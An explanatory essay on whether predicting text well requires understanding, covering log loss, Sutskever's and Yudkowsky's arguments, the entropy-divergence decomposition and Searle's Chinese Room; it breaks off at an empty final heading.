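# Does predicting sequences require understanding? The claim that imitation can be as useful as comprehension

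## What it means to predict text and to understand a subject

A language model is a computer program that reads a text and gives a probability to each piece of text that might come next. In the first stage of their training, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants learned only to continue passages from a very large body of writing. Researchers disagree over whether a program can do this well without understanding what the writing is about, and over whether understanding matters if the continuations are good enough to use.

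Suppose a system has learned only to continue texts about computers, and someone gives it this line from a programming exercise: "The register holds 3. The program adds 4 to it, then doubles the result. The register now holds". (A register is a small store for one number inside a processor.) The system continues with "14", which is right. It may have followed the program step by step, or the same exercise may have appeared in its training text, or it may have produced a small even number because those are common in such places, and happened to be right. One correct continuation is not enough to tell which of these happened. Even someone who knew exactly what happened inside the system might hesitate to say whether it understands computers, because people use the word "understand" for several different things.

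### Prediction and its score

Language models work on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". To predict the next token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far.

The usual score for a prediction is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Even a perfect predictor has some loss when the source is random. It gives each face of a fair die a probability of 1/6, so its loss is about 2.6 bits on every throw.

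In the register exercise, a system that has learned only that the text ends with a smallish number might spread its probability evenly over eight candidates, for a loss of 3 bits. A system that gives "14" a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit. To achieve that lower loss, it needs either a memory of the exercise or some way of working out the answer, which is the simplest link between prediction and understanding. But in a chapter of 1,000 tokens, two bits change the average loss by only 0.002 bits per token. Spelling, grammar and stock phrases account for much of the rest, so a system can have a good average loss and still be ignorant of quite a lot about registers.

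*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how training works. The model starts with random settings, predicts each token of a sequence, and receives a loss for each prediction. An automatic procedure lowers the loss by adjusting the settings so that the true sequence becomes more probable. The sum of these losses is also the number of bits that someone with the same model would need to store the text, which is why people often describe prediction as compression. Greene tested Qwen3-14B on news articles from 2026. The model needed about 0.60 bits per byte of text, while the compression program gzip needed 3.03. The articles were published a year after the model's release, so it is unlikely to have memorized them. However, the 0.60 figure excludes the size of the model, and including it raises the total for this one-megabyte sample to about 112,000 bits per byte. The saving therefore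 depends on a very large number of regularities that the model had learned from other text.

Developers treat the score as a serious measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most modern AI methods harness what comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and he releases the company's own figures. On a fixed set of OpenAI's code, kept out of training, the average loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model, according to Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. These losses use natural logarithms, so they correspond to a typical probability for the true token of 37%, 40% and 47%. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did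 from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that the loss measures prediction and not success at tasks, though he finds it striking how well the two go together.

### From predictor to assistant

During pretraining, a model learns only to predict text. A model that has had no other training is called a base model. Keller and Eisenmann describe the main forms of post-training, the stage that follows: developers train the model on examples of instructions and responses, human raters mark which outputs they prefer, and further training teaches the model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the model's knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it.

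Commercial assistants are trained to predict text and then also rewarded for being right or helpful, and that reward may have produced abilities that prediction alone would not. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, are therefore a cleaner test of what prediction does. The difference between the two is small if post-training only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, but that has to be shown case by case.

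Predicting text also differs from imitating it. To produce text, a program repeatedly draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. The resulting sample imitates the source if it resembles what the source would produce. Anyone can imitate a fair die perfectly by throwing another one, without any insight into dice. Imitating a textbook can be easier than predicting it, because an imitator can write any exercise, including one with an easy answer, while a predictor has to handle whichever exercise the textbook contains. Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses this difference in his post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He writes that the training task is to put as much probability as possible on the next token, for all the text on the Internet.

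A low loss on human writing does not guarantee that a model can generate a long, coherent text, because any error it makes while sampling becomes part of the text it continues. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter gives the example of a model that writes chess commentary and states that the queen has been captured when it has not. Chess books seldom contain that mistake, so the model is now continuing a text unlike those it learned from, and it continues as if the error were true. Another commenter replies that people make such slips too, then notice and fix them, and that a model might do the same.

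### Five things people mean by "understanding"

In the thinnest sense, understanding is reliable performance, which means that the system keeps giving right answers over some range of questions. Functional understanding also requires an internal model of the subject that the system uses to answer correctly in new and changed situations. In the register case, something inside the system would have to represent the number in the register and change as the program runs, so that the answer stays right when "adds 4" becomes "subtracts 1". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers a similar definition, in which a system understands when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to its target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that present systems often meet this standard but fall short of the scientific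 ideal, partly because they do little to unify what they have learned.

Others require grounded meaning, a connection between symbols and the things they stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system without it to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, a comparison that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses to present the sceptical case. A further requirement is a grasp of why something is so, which means not only getting 14 but seeing why doubling before the addition would have given 10. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) put something similar at the top of a three-tier scale. They call it "principled understanding", which a model has when a compact rule replaces a collection of memorised facts. The middle tier is a grasp of particular facts and changing states, and the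 lowest is the possession of concepts. The last requirement is conscious comprehension, the experience of seeing the point.

Some of these senses entail others. Functional understanding entails reliable performance, at least over the situations that the internal model covers, since it is defined as having a model that yields right answers. But reliable performance does not entail functional understanding, because a program can score well without an internal model. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of observations. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, and so ignores air resistance. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, but LOOK-UP has no answer for a time that is missing from its table. Its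 advantage therefore disappears once the test includes enough new cases. A large part of the dispute between the two sides is about how wide a test must be before only a program with a real model could pass it.

Grasping why something is so entails having a functional understanding of it. On the philosopher James Woodward's view, which Chen and colleagues report, grasping why means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Functional understanding does not entail a grasp of why, because a system could track a register correctly through every step without containing any general principle. A system that grasps why also does not necessarily score higher than one that doesn't, as EQUATION illustrates.

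Grounding is independent of most of the other senses of understanding. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, it is firmly connected to falling objects but has very little understanding in the other senses. The reader of the Chinese–Chinese dictionary might work out many relations among words without connecting any of them to a thing. Freeborn's definition includes a modest form of grounding because it requires stable links to the target. The conscious feeling of understanding does not entail any of the other senses, since people often have it and are wrong. Philosophers disagree over whether some kinds of understanding require experience, and log loss cannot settle the question. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a bowling ball beside a peppercorn.

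### How the dispute has moved since 2022

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes two camps in the early debate. One held that networks such as GPT-3 truly understood language, though not yet at a human level. The other held that predicting words had taught them the form of language without its meaning, and that anyone who thought otherwise had fallen for the Eliza effect, the human tendency to credit a machine with understanding when it shows even slight signs of humanlike language. A survey that year asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

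A strong example for the sceptics comes from a test of BERT, an early language model. The test gave BERT an argument, such as that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT then had to choose which statement fitted the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. It came close to human performance. Researchers then found that certain words, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the data to remove these cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing.

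Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on highly compressed causal models, such as Newton's explanation of planetary motion by gravity. They ask whether it is simply a category error to speak of understanding in language models, whether these models build anything like such compressed theories, and, if not, whether enormous systems of correlations could still produce equivalent abilities, which they call "competence without comprehension". They also wrote that the systems of the day showed only limited signs of abilities such as robust abstract reasoning. That judgement is now out of date, since language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as Keller and Eisenmann note. Their questions are still relevant, because one would expect stronger performance whether models build compressed theories or rely on correlations.

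Chen and colleagues map the current debate, which depends less on optimism about machines than on what "understanding" means. Model-based accounts define understanding by what a system has inside it, while ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. Either kind may add a requirement about the system's history, such as contact with the things it represents, or about its experience. So two scientists can agree on every fact about LOOK-UP and EQUATION and still disagree about which one understands falling objects. They may also be talking about different systems, since "does it understand?" can be about language models in general, one trained model, or a model with internet access and a person writing its prompts.

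In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, a view near one end of the range. They accuse sceptics of moving from "it is autocomplete" to "it is just autocomplete", which is no better than inferring that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player. They also argue that bizarre mistakes don't show the absence of a mind, since children make them too. The deflationary view, at the other end, is that a language model only matches patterns in word counts. Beckmann and Queloz describe this view in order to reject it. In his essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander similarly objects that "next-token predictor" describes what a system is trained to do but leaves open how the system does it. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution,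 in which the simple requirements to survive and reproduce led to territories and social bonds.

These replies defeat the argument that a simple training goal implies simple machinery, but they do not show that any given model understands anything. Beckmann and Queloz themselves think that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in the same network. If they are right, whether a model understands has to be judged task by task.

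### Four claims that sound like one

"Prediction implies understanding" can mean any of the following, where understanding has its functional sense:

1. A perfect predictor must understand what it predicts.
2. A good predictor of limited size must understand.
3. Training a predictor, as developers now do it, tends to produce understanding.
4. Success at prediction is evidence of understanding.

Nobody has a perfect predictor for any rich subject, so only argument can settle the claim that perfect prediction requires understanding. The claim already fails for small subjects. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) observe that a table of move sequences could perfectly predict every board position in tic-tac-toe, and they see no use in saying that such a table has a model of the game. Defenders can answer that no table could cover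 all of human writing, but that answer relies on limited size, so it belongs to the separate claim about good predictors of limited size. The evidence for that claim concerns how much a system can store and compute, and whether every way of compressing a subject well enough amounts to a model of it. A proof about perfect predictors would not automatically apply to real ones, because a real predictor can fail exactly where understanding is needed and lose very little on its average score.

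Experiments can test whether training tends to produce understanding. Researchers can look inside a trained network for a model of the subject, alter that model, and see whether the output changes to match. A positive result would apply only to the networks and subjects tested, and a different system might still predict equally well by other means.

The claim about evidence is the weakest and the easiest to defend. Its force varies enormously from test to test, depending on how often a system without understanding would do equally well. Suppose that a system with functional understanding passes a test nine times in ten, and that an observer starts at even odds on whether a given system has it. If systems without understanding pass eight times in ten, a pass raises the observer's probability of understanding only to 53%. If they pass one time in ten, it raises that probability to 90%. BERT's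 first score turned out to be uninformative, which researchers could discover only by finding the cue and removing it.

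## The case that predicting well requires understanding

The best-known statement of this case comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist in 2023. In March of that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a system which learns to predict human writing might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, saying that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality", by which he meant whatever in the world led to that token. He accepted that such a system learns statistics, but argued that to compress them it has to understand what about the world produces them. What people write comes from their thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things, and he thought a good enough predictor could deduce all of these from the text. It could then work out how a hypothetical person with far greater mental ability than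 the rest of us would behave.

Unlike the others, that last step assumes that what a predictor learned about ordinary people extends to an imaginary genius. Sutskever claimed this only "to a pretty decent degree". Training corrects the predictor's wrong guesses about real people's writing, but nobody can score its guesses about a genius who doesn't exist.

His most persuasive example is in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on the day after GPT-4's release. He describes a long detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone in a room and announces that the name of the murderer is... Predicting the next word well seems to require having understood the book.

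If there are eight suspects, a reader who has followed nothing gives each a probability of 1/8 and has a loss of 3 bits. A reader who has solved the case has a loss of almost zero. But a reader can also improve on 1/8 without following any clues. Anyone who reads enough of these novels notices that the murderer is seldom the first person the police arrest, and knowing this might lower the loss to 2 bits. Sutskever's argument assumes that such tricks stop helping at some point, after which only following the plot can lower the loss any further.

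He argues that text is "a projection of the world", and that the more accurately a network predicts it, the more detail the network represents about the people and situations behind it. As early evidence, he cited an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit in the network came to track whether the review was favourable, which helps with prediction because a reviewer's mood affects which characters come next. Learning to predict did lead this network to represent something behind the text, although a reviewer's mood is much simpler than a murder plot.

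By November 2025 Sutskever had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, and he was more struck by what the models lacked. In *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), a second interview, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described asking a model to fix a bug in a program. It introduced a second bug, and when he pointed this out it brought back the first. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. He added that a fifteen-year-old has met a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply".

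Sutskever did not withdraw the earlier argument. Both of his explanations for the bugs concern post-training, which may make models too single-minded, and for which developers may choose tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. A few days later he wrote on X that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reports. His two positions are compatible, because perfect prediction could require understanding even if actual models get much of their low loss from having seen so much text that they seldom need to generalise. But if they do, a low loss is weaker evidence of understanding than it seemed in 2023, just as an examiner learns less from a high mark when the student has already practised every type of question.

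### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Patel's suggestion, that a system trained on human text cannot outdo the humans who wrote it, was also Yudkowsky's target in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, which he posted in April 2023. Somewhere on the Internet, he supposes, there is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Take the line "8051, 83, 97". Whoever wrote it presumably chose 83 and 97 and multiplied them. A predictor that reads from left to right meets 8051 first, and to give 83 a high probability it has to find the factors. (Once 83 is on the page, the 97 needs only a division.)

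With numbers this small, factoring takes at most a couple of dozen trial divisions. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still quick, but ordinary computers have no known practical way to recover the factors, and much of modern cryptography depends on this difficulty. So predicting a text may take far more ability than writing it did. Yudkowsky does not expect GPT models to factor large numbers. He uses the example to show that the writer's intelligence does not limit how much intelligence prediction can require.

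The difficulty comes from the order of the text. If the line were "83, 97, 8051", the predictor would only have to multiply. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) tests this by training GPT models, some forwards and some backwards, on 100 million random pairs of primes below 100,000, each pair with its product. Since a string contains the same information in both directions, a predictor with unlimited computing power would have the same total loss either way. Any gap must come from limits on what the models can learn or compute.

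*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) contains a formal version of Yudkowsky's asymmetry between producing text and predicting it. Take sentences of the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", where the primes are large and random. A program that can fill in the sentence in any order can produce these quickly by choosing the primes first and multiplying them to get m. But if factoring is hard, no efficient program that writes one token at a time, using only the text so far, can come close to producing the same sentences with the same frequencies. For long enough numbers, the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is because anyone who had such a program could factor a number by giving it the start of the sentence, with that number as m, and reading off the answer. So if factoring is as hard as people believe, no practical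 language model will reach the minimum loss on this kind of text.

Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary writing. To predict the results section of a paper, a model has to foresee laboratory results that the scientists only had to report. An author may spend days on a passage that a model has to predict in one pass, token by token. Predicting which mistake a person will make requires a detailed understanding of that person, which the person doesn't need in order to make it. An actress who could predict her character's mistakes and act them out would be less error-prone than the character. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a recent post in the newsletter AGI Friday, restates the argument for readers who assume that a model can't surpass the cleverest people in its training text, an assumption the post's author held for a long time.

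Yudkowsky also wrote that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that human brains also predict, since part of their work is to anticipate signals from the senses. Pursued without limits, that task is as hard as predicting the Internet, because both amount to understanding everything in the observable universe that anyone could understand. The difference lies in how brains and language models spend their limited resources. Kulveit also pointed out that some people try to predict lottery numbers, and that we learn very little about their minds from how hard that is. In the later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading, that the training goal still rewards improvement once a model has reached human level. That is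 enough to answer Patel's suggestion, but it does not establish how far any model will get.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that a sufficiently good predictor would become much smarter than a human. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *by* predicting it. His test is to compare a model's direct predictions of how news stories will turn out with the answers it reaches by predicting the words of a person thinking through the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability consists of steps it learned to copy from people, and those steps lead to right conclusions in the model for the same reasons they do in people. Christiano thought each method would be better in some respects. He expected copying human steps to be the most useful way to apply models to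 most economically valuable tasks until models came much closer to perfect prediction.

The primes show why the distinction matters. A model that cannot go directly from 8051 to its factor 83 may still have been trained on many worked examples in which someone tries 7, then 11, then 13, and notes each remainder. Each line is easy to predict from the one before, including the answer at the end. A model that predicts each line in turn has factored the number by imitating people. If this also works for numbers that don't appear in its training text, the model meets the functional standard of understanding, at least for factoring, though it lacks the superhuman insight that Yudkowsky's list seemed to require.

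A similar exchange in the comments concerned chess. One commenter argued that a model trained only on human games would mostly learn to model the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and would lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win. Another replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the training games begin with the name of the winner, someone can write "White wins" at the top, and a good enough predictor should then produce winning moves for White. This reply has the same form as the example of the primes and a similar weakness. In human games White often wins because Black blunders, so the heading may make bad moves by Black more likely, as much as it does brilliant moves by White.

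### What shaped a system and how it works

Many people resist the idea that predicting well requires understanding because "it only predicts the next token" sounds shallow. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* tries to change their minds. The journalist Kelsey Piper had argued in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) that predicting text is only one stage in building AI systems. Some readers replied that the later stages are just layers on top of a next-token predictor. Alexander thinks these readers confuse what shaped a system with what goes on inside it.

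He compares how humans and language models came to be. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, and AI companies fill evolution's role for language models. Evolution could not write everything a person needs into the genome, so it supplied ways of learning from experience. In the most powerful of these, according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain keeps predicting its next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next token. Both kinds of learning build a model of the world because knowledge of the world improves prediction. Someone who meets a tiger, for example, can better predict what will happen next if they know about tigers. A child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But people doing sums don't think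 about reproduction or about predicting the teacher.

Alexander's example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to count the characters in the current line and compare the count with the usual line length. A separate signal for every possible count would take about 100 dimensions, and a single signal that grew with the count would be too imprecise. According to Alexander, the network instead places the counts along a helix in six dimensions and compares two of them by a kind of rotation. Next-token prediction therefore produced a mechanism that counts and compares, which is very different from a table of which token tends to follow which.

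The comparison with evolution does not guarantee that training leads to understanding. Natural selection produced mathematicians, but it also produced barnacles, which survive and reproduce without doing arithmetic. Line breaks follow an exact rule and are very common in training text, so if training finds a proper mechanism for anything, we would expect it to find one for them. Alexander's comparison makes it reasonable to look for understanding inside a predictor, but concluding that it must be there requires a premise about what a low loss requires.

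### What the log loss determines

Sutskever's remarks about compression rest on a standard result. Let P(x) be the probability that the source produces token x after a given text, and Q(x) the probability that the predictor gives it. The predictor's average loss, if the source is left to produce that token again and again, is

expected loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

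and the sums run over all possible tokens. H(P) is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable it is in itself. D(P‖Q) is the divergence of the predictor from the source. To derive the result, write −log₂ Q(x) as −log₂ P(x) + log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)) and take the average. The entropy does not depend on the predictor. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P for every token. So a predictor reaches the minimum loss only by matching the source's probabilities exactly.

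Suppose that each line of Yudkowsky's list contains a product followed by its factors, two different two-digit primes with the smaller first, and that every pair is equally likely. There are 21 such primes and 210 pairs, so the entropy is log₂ 210, or about 7.7 bits per line. All of it comes from the product, which determines the two primes. A predictor that cannot factor might spread its probability evenly over the 20 primes that can come first, which adds about 4.3 bits of loss per line, for a total of about 12.0. Eliminating that extra loss requires giving the right prime a probability of 1 after every product, so perfect prediction of this list requires getting the factors right every time.

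However, predicting the smaller prime factor of 8051 does not require any particular method. A predictor could divide 8051 by one prime after another. It could use the fact that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). It could also use size and last digits. The smaller prime must be below 90, because 90² is too large, and at least 83, because the larger prime is at most 97. That leaves 83 and 89, but 89 would have to be paired with 97, and their product ends in 3. Or the predictor could look up the answer in a 210-line table. All four methods give 83 a probability of 1, so they have the same loss. Their results would differ if three-digit primes were added to the list, because trial division would still work but the table would not contain the new products.

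The formal literature also defines good prediction without reference to method. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) defines a predictor's quality as the distance between the true distribution over sequences and the distribution the predictor generates, regardless of how the predictor works. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) concerns the hidden state, the set of numbers that a network computes from the text so far. Even when the hidden state contains everything needed for perfect prediction, the predictions determine it only up to an invertible transformation, so the network could store the same information in many different codes. Defenders can accept this, since a recoded model of a subject is still a model of it. The table of 210 lines is a bigger problem for them because, as with the tic-tac-toe table, only a limit on size could rule it out,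 and the decomposition contains no such limit.

Achieving the minimum loss also doesn't constrain how a predictor continues texts that the source never produces. If three-digit primes never occur in the list, a perfect predictor of the list may continue them in any way. Functional understanding depends partly on how a predictor handles such new and changed situations. The gap is smaller for a source as varied as the Internet, where very many situations have some chance of occurring. But that chance can be very small, and the loss weights each situation by how often it occurs.

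A perfect predictor also doesn't need to resemble the process it predicts. For example, the predictor has to factor numbers that the writer of the list multiplied. Kolter and Wilson (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue more generally that for observers with limited computing power, learning to predict data can produce programs more complex than the process that generated the data. This argument fits Yudkowsky's view better than the idea that a predictor acquires a copy of the writer's mind. If it is right, a predictor could understand a subject very well and still use methods that no author of its training text used.

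### When the hard tokens are rare

Real models do not reach the minimum. The average loss that developers measure estimates the sum of the entropy and the divergence, and the entropy of human writing is unknown. A falling loss therefore shows that a model is getting closer to the source, but nobody can tell how much it has left to learn.

A small difference in loss can hide a large difference in understanding. Suppose one token in 1,000 has to be worked out. A model that works it out can be certain of the answer, while a model that guesses gives it a probability of 1/10. The guesser loses log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on that token, which averages to about 0.0033 bits per token over all 1,000. A model that gives every true token a probability of 40% would save about as much by raising that figure to 40.1%. Sutskever's detective novel is a more extreme case. If the book is 100,000 tokens long,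 the 3 bits at stake in the murderer's name come to 0.00003 bits per token, so two models could have nearly the same loss even if only one can solve the case.

Defenders reply that training continues past the easy gains. A model learns spelling, grammar and stock phrases early, so the gains left for further training are small, and many of them come from tokens that need computation. The training procedure also responds to the loss on individual tokens, not only to the average. A loss of 3.3 bits on a single token is a large error, and it changes the model's settings accordingly. A training text of 10 trillion tokens would give the model 10 billion such errors to learn from.

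I would not expect this reply to hold everywhere, an unsympathetic critic might say, and the primes bear the critic out.

Factoring numbers of several hundred digits would lower the loss, but there is no practicable method for training to find. Even where a method exists, it competes with shortcuts and memorisation. A rule of thumb that raises the guesser's probability from 1/10 to 1/2 leaves only 0.001 bits per token for real computation to save. The Internet also contains a vast number of rare facts, and storing one more lowers the loss too. The decomposition does not show that training will exhaust the shortcuts and facts first.

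Christiano compared a system that settles at an intermediate score to a rock paper scissors player who sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a trained player wins a third of the time, it is playing no better than chance, and the difficulty of perfect play is not evidence of its skill. Language models do far better than chance, and their measured losses are still falling. Still, the analogy shows that the argument from perfect prediction must be supplemented by evidence about what a given model has learned at the loss it has reached.

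### Sums about sheep

Another objection would apply even to a perfect predictor. Suppose someone teaches you to count sheep by adding up herds, but you only ever see the sums. After a million of them you can complete "5 + 4 =" without fail, but you have learned nothing about sheep.

This is true, and it is consistent with the compression argument, properly stated. A predictor can learn about whatever affects the sequence it is trained on. From the sums, it can learn addition but nothing about sheep, because the sums would be the same if the herds were goats. No amount of training on the sums could distinguish the two cases, since both give every token the same probability. The predictor will also make mistakes when addition alone doesn't give the number of sheep. For example, five ewes and four rams kept in the same field may breed, so there may well be more than nine animals by spring.

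"The underlying reality" in Sutskever's sentence can only mean the parts of reality that leave traces in the text. Ordinary writing carries traces of much more than sums do. People write about wool, lambing, sheepdogs and the price of mutton, and a predictor has to avoid confusing them. Sutskever gave Huang the example of colour, saying that networks trained only on text, which have never processed an image, still place red closer to orange than to blue. Information about the visible world leaks into text, he said, but slowly, so a learner needs far more words than it would need pictures. One can also reply that anybody who writes down what a language model fails to grasp about sheep adds it to the text. That reply works for whatever people can put into words, but less well for what it feels like to hold a struggling ewe.

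The New Savanna blog post *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024) makes a related point against Sutskever. Text carries the structure of its writers' thinking about the world, which differs from the structure of the world itself, and a model of the text lacks the access to the world that the writers had. A predictor trained on medieval astronomy would give a high probability to the statement that the Sun goes round the Earth, which matches what the astronomers believed but is false.

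But astronomers also recorded where they saw the planets, and those records depended on where the planets actually were, whatever the astronomers believed. Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century measurements of Mars did not quite fit any theory of the time, including his own. A system that predicted them as well as possible would have needed a more accurate description of the planet's orbit than any Brahe had.

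## The case that imitation can succeed without understanding

Long before large language models existed, the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker does, without understanding a word of it. If such a man is possible, excellent answers do not prove understanding, and a predictor that names the murderer in the detective novel in Sutskever's example may not have understood the book.

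### The man in the room

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people would infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained an outline of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that a suitable program literally understands such stories, a view that Searle called strong AI.

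To test this view, Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He is in a locked room and cannot read Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English that identify symbols only by shape and tell him which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are a restaurant outline, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He has the symbols and the program, which is everything the computer has, but he does not understand Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

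Searle's argument applies to any program, however sophisticated, because he thinks a person could follow any formal rules without knowing what the symbols mean. The rules could even be the arithmetic of a language model, which a person could in principle do on paper. For a model with 70 billion adjustable settings, each token takes roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions. A person doing one per second without sleeping would need about 4,400 years per token. Most readers picture a man with a rule book and a pencil and feel sure that nothing there understands Chinese, but it is less clear that anyone's intuitions are reliable about a calculation of this size.

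The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and even work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro defends the systems reply by pointing to the brain. No single neuron or brain region understands language, yet people do, so a system can understand even if none of its parts does. This is a good answer to the original room, but it doesn't address the version in which the man has memorised the rules, because he is then the whole system rather than a part of it.

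The memorised version relies on a different assumption, that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, then no process inside him does. Suppose he also memorises the rules of a chess program, written in shapes that mean nothing to him. He would play good chess without knowing that he was playing. If someone asked him whether his bishop was in danger, he would have no idea what they meant, yet the procedure in his head would track the bishop and move it to safety. So his ignorance is weak evidence about what the procedure represents.

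Searle considered a reply of this kind, in which the man contains an English subsystem and a Chinese one. He objected that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand things too, since digestion also fits that description. This is a reasonable warning against attributing minds too freely, but the Chinese subsystem can correctly answer new questions about a restaurant, which a stomach can't do.

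Others proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to the world. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this robot reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still sees only shapes. However, the camera and arms connect the symbols to things whether or not he knows it. The robot reply is therefore a better account of grounding than Searle allows, though it gives no reason to think that the robot experiences anything.

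Searle thinks the computer lacks intentionality, the property some mental states have of being about something. A computer prints "4" after "2 plus 2 equals", but he writes that it has no idea that "4" means 4. He believes that brains produce intentionality through their biology, and he allows that Martians made of different stuff might have it too. But he holds that simulating the process isn't enough to produce intentionality, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

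Whether the rainstorm is a good comparison depends on which sense of understanding is meant. A simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated chess player really plays chess. Functional understanding seems similar to addition, because a simulation that tracks what happened to the hamburger and uses this to answer new questions meets the definition. Conscious comprehension may be more like rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also separates consciousness from understanding language, noting that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. It describes Searle's wider target as functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of.

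So Searle's argument is about literal meaning and perhaps experience. It does not show that imitation can succeed without functional understanding, because Searle assumes that the rules work. Rules that give the right answer about the burned hamburger, and about any other restaurant story, seem to need some internal record of what happened and what people usually do about it, unless the rule book lists every possible conversation in advance.

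### A machine that looks up its answers

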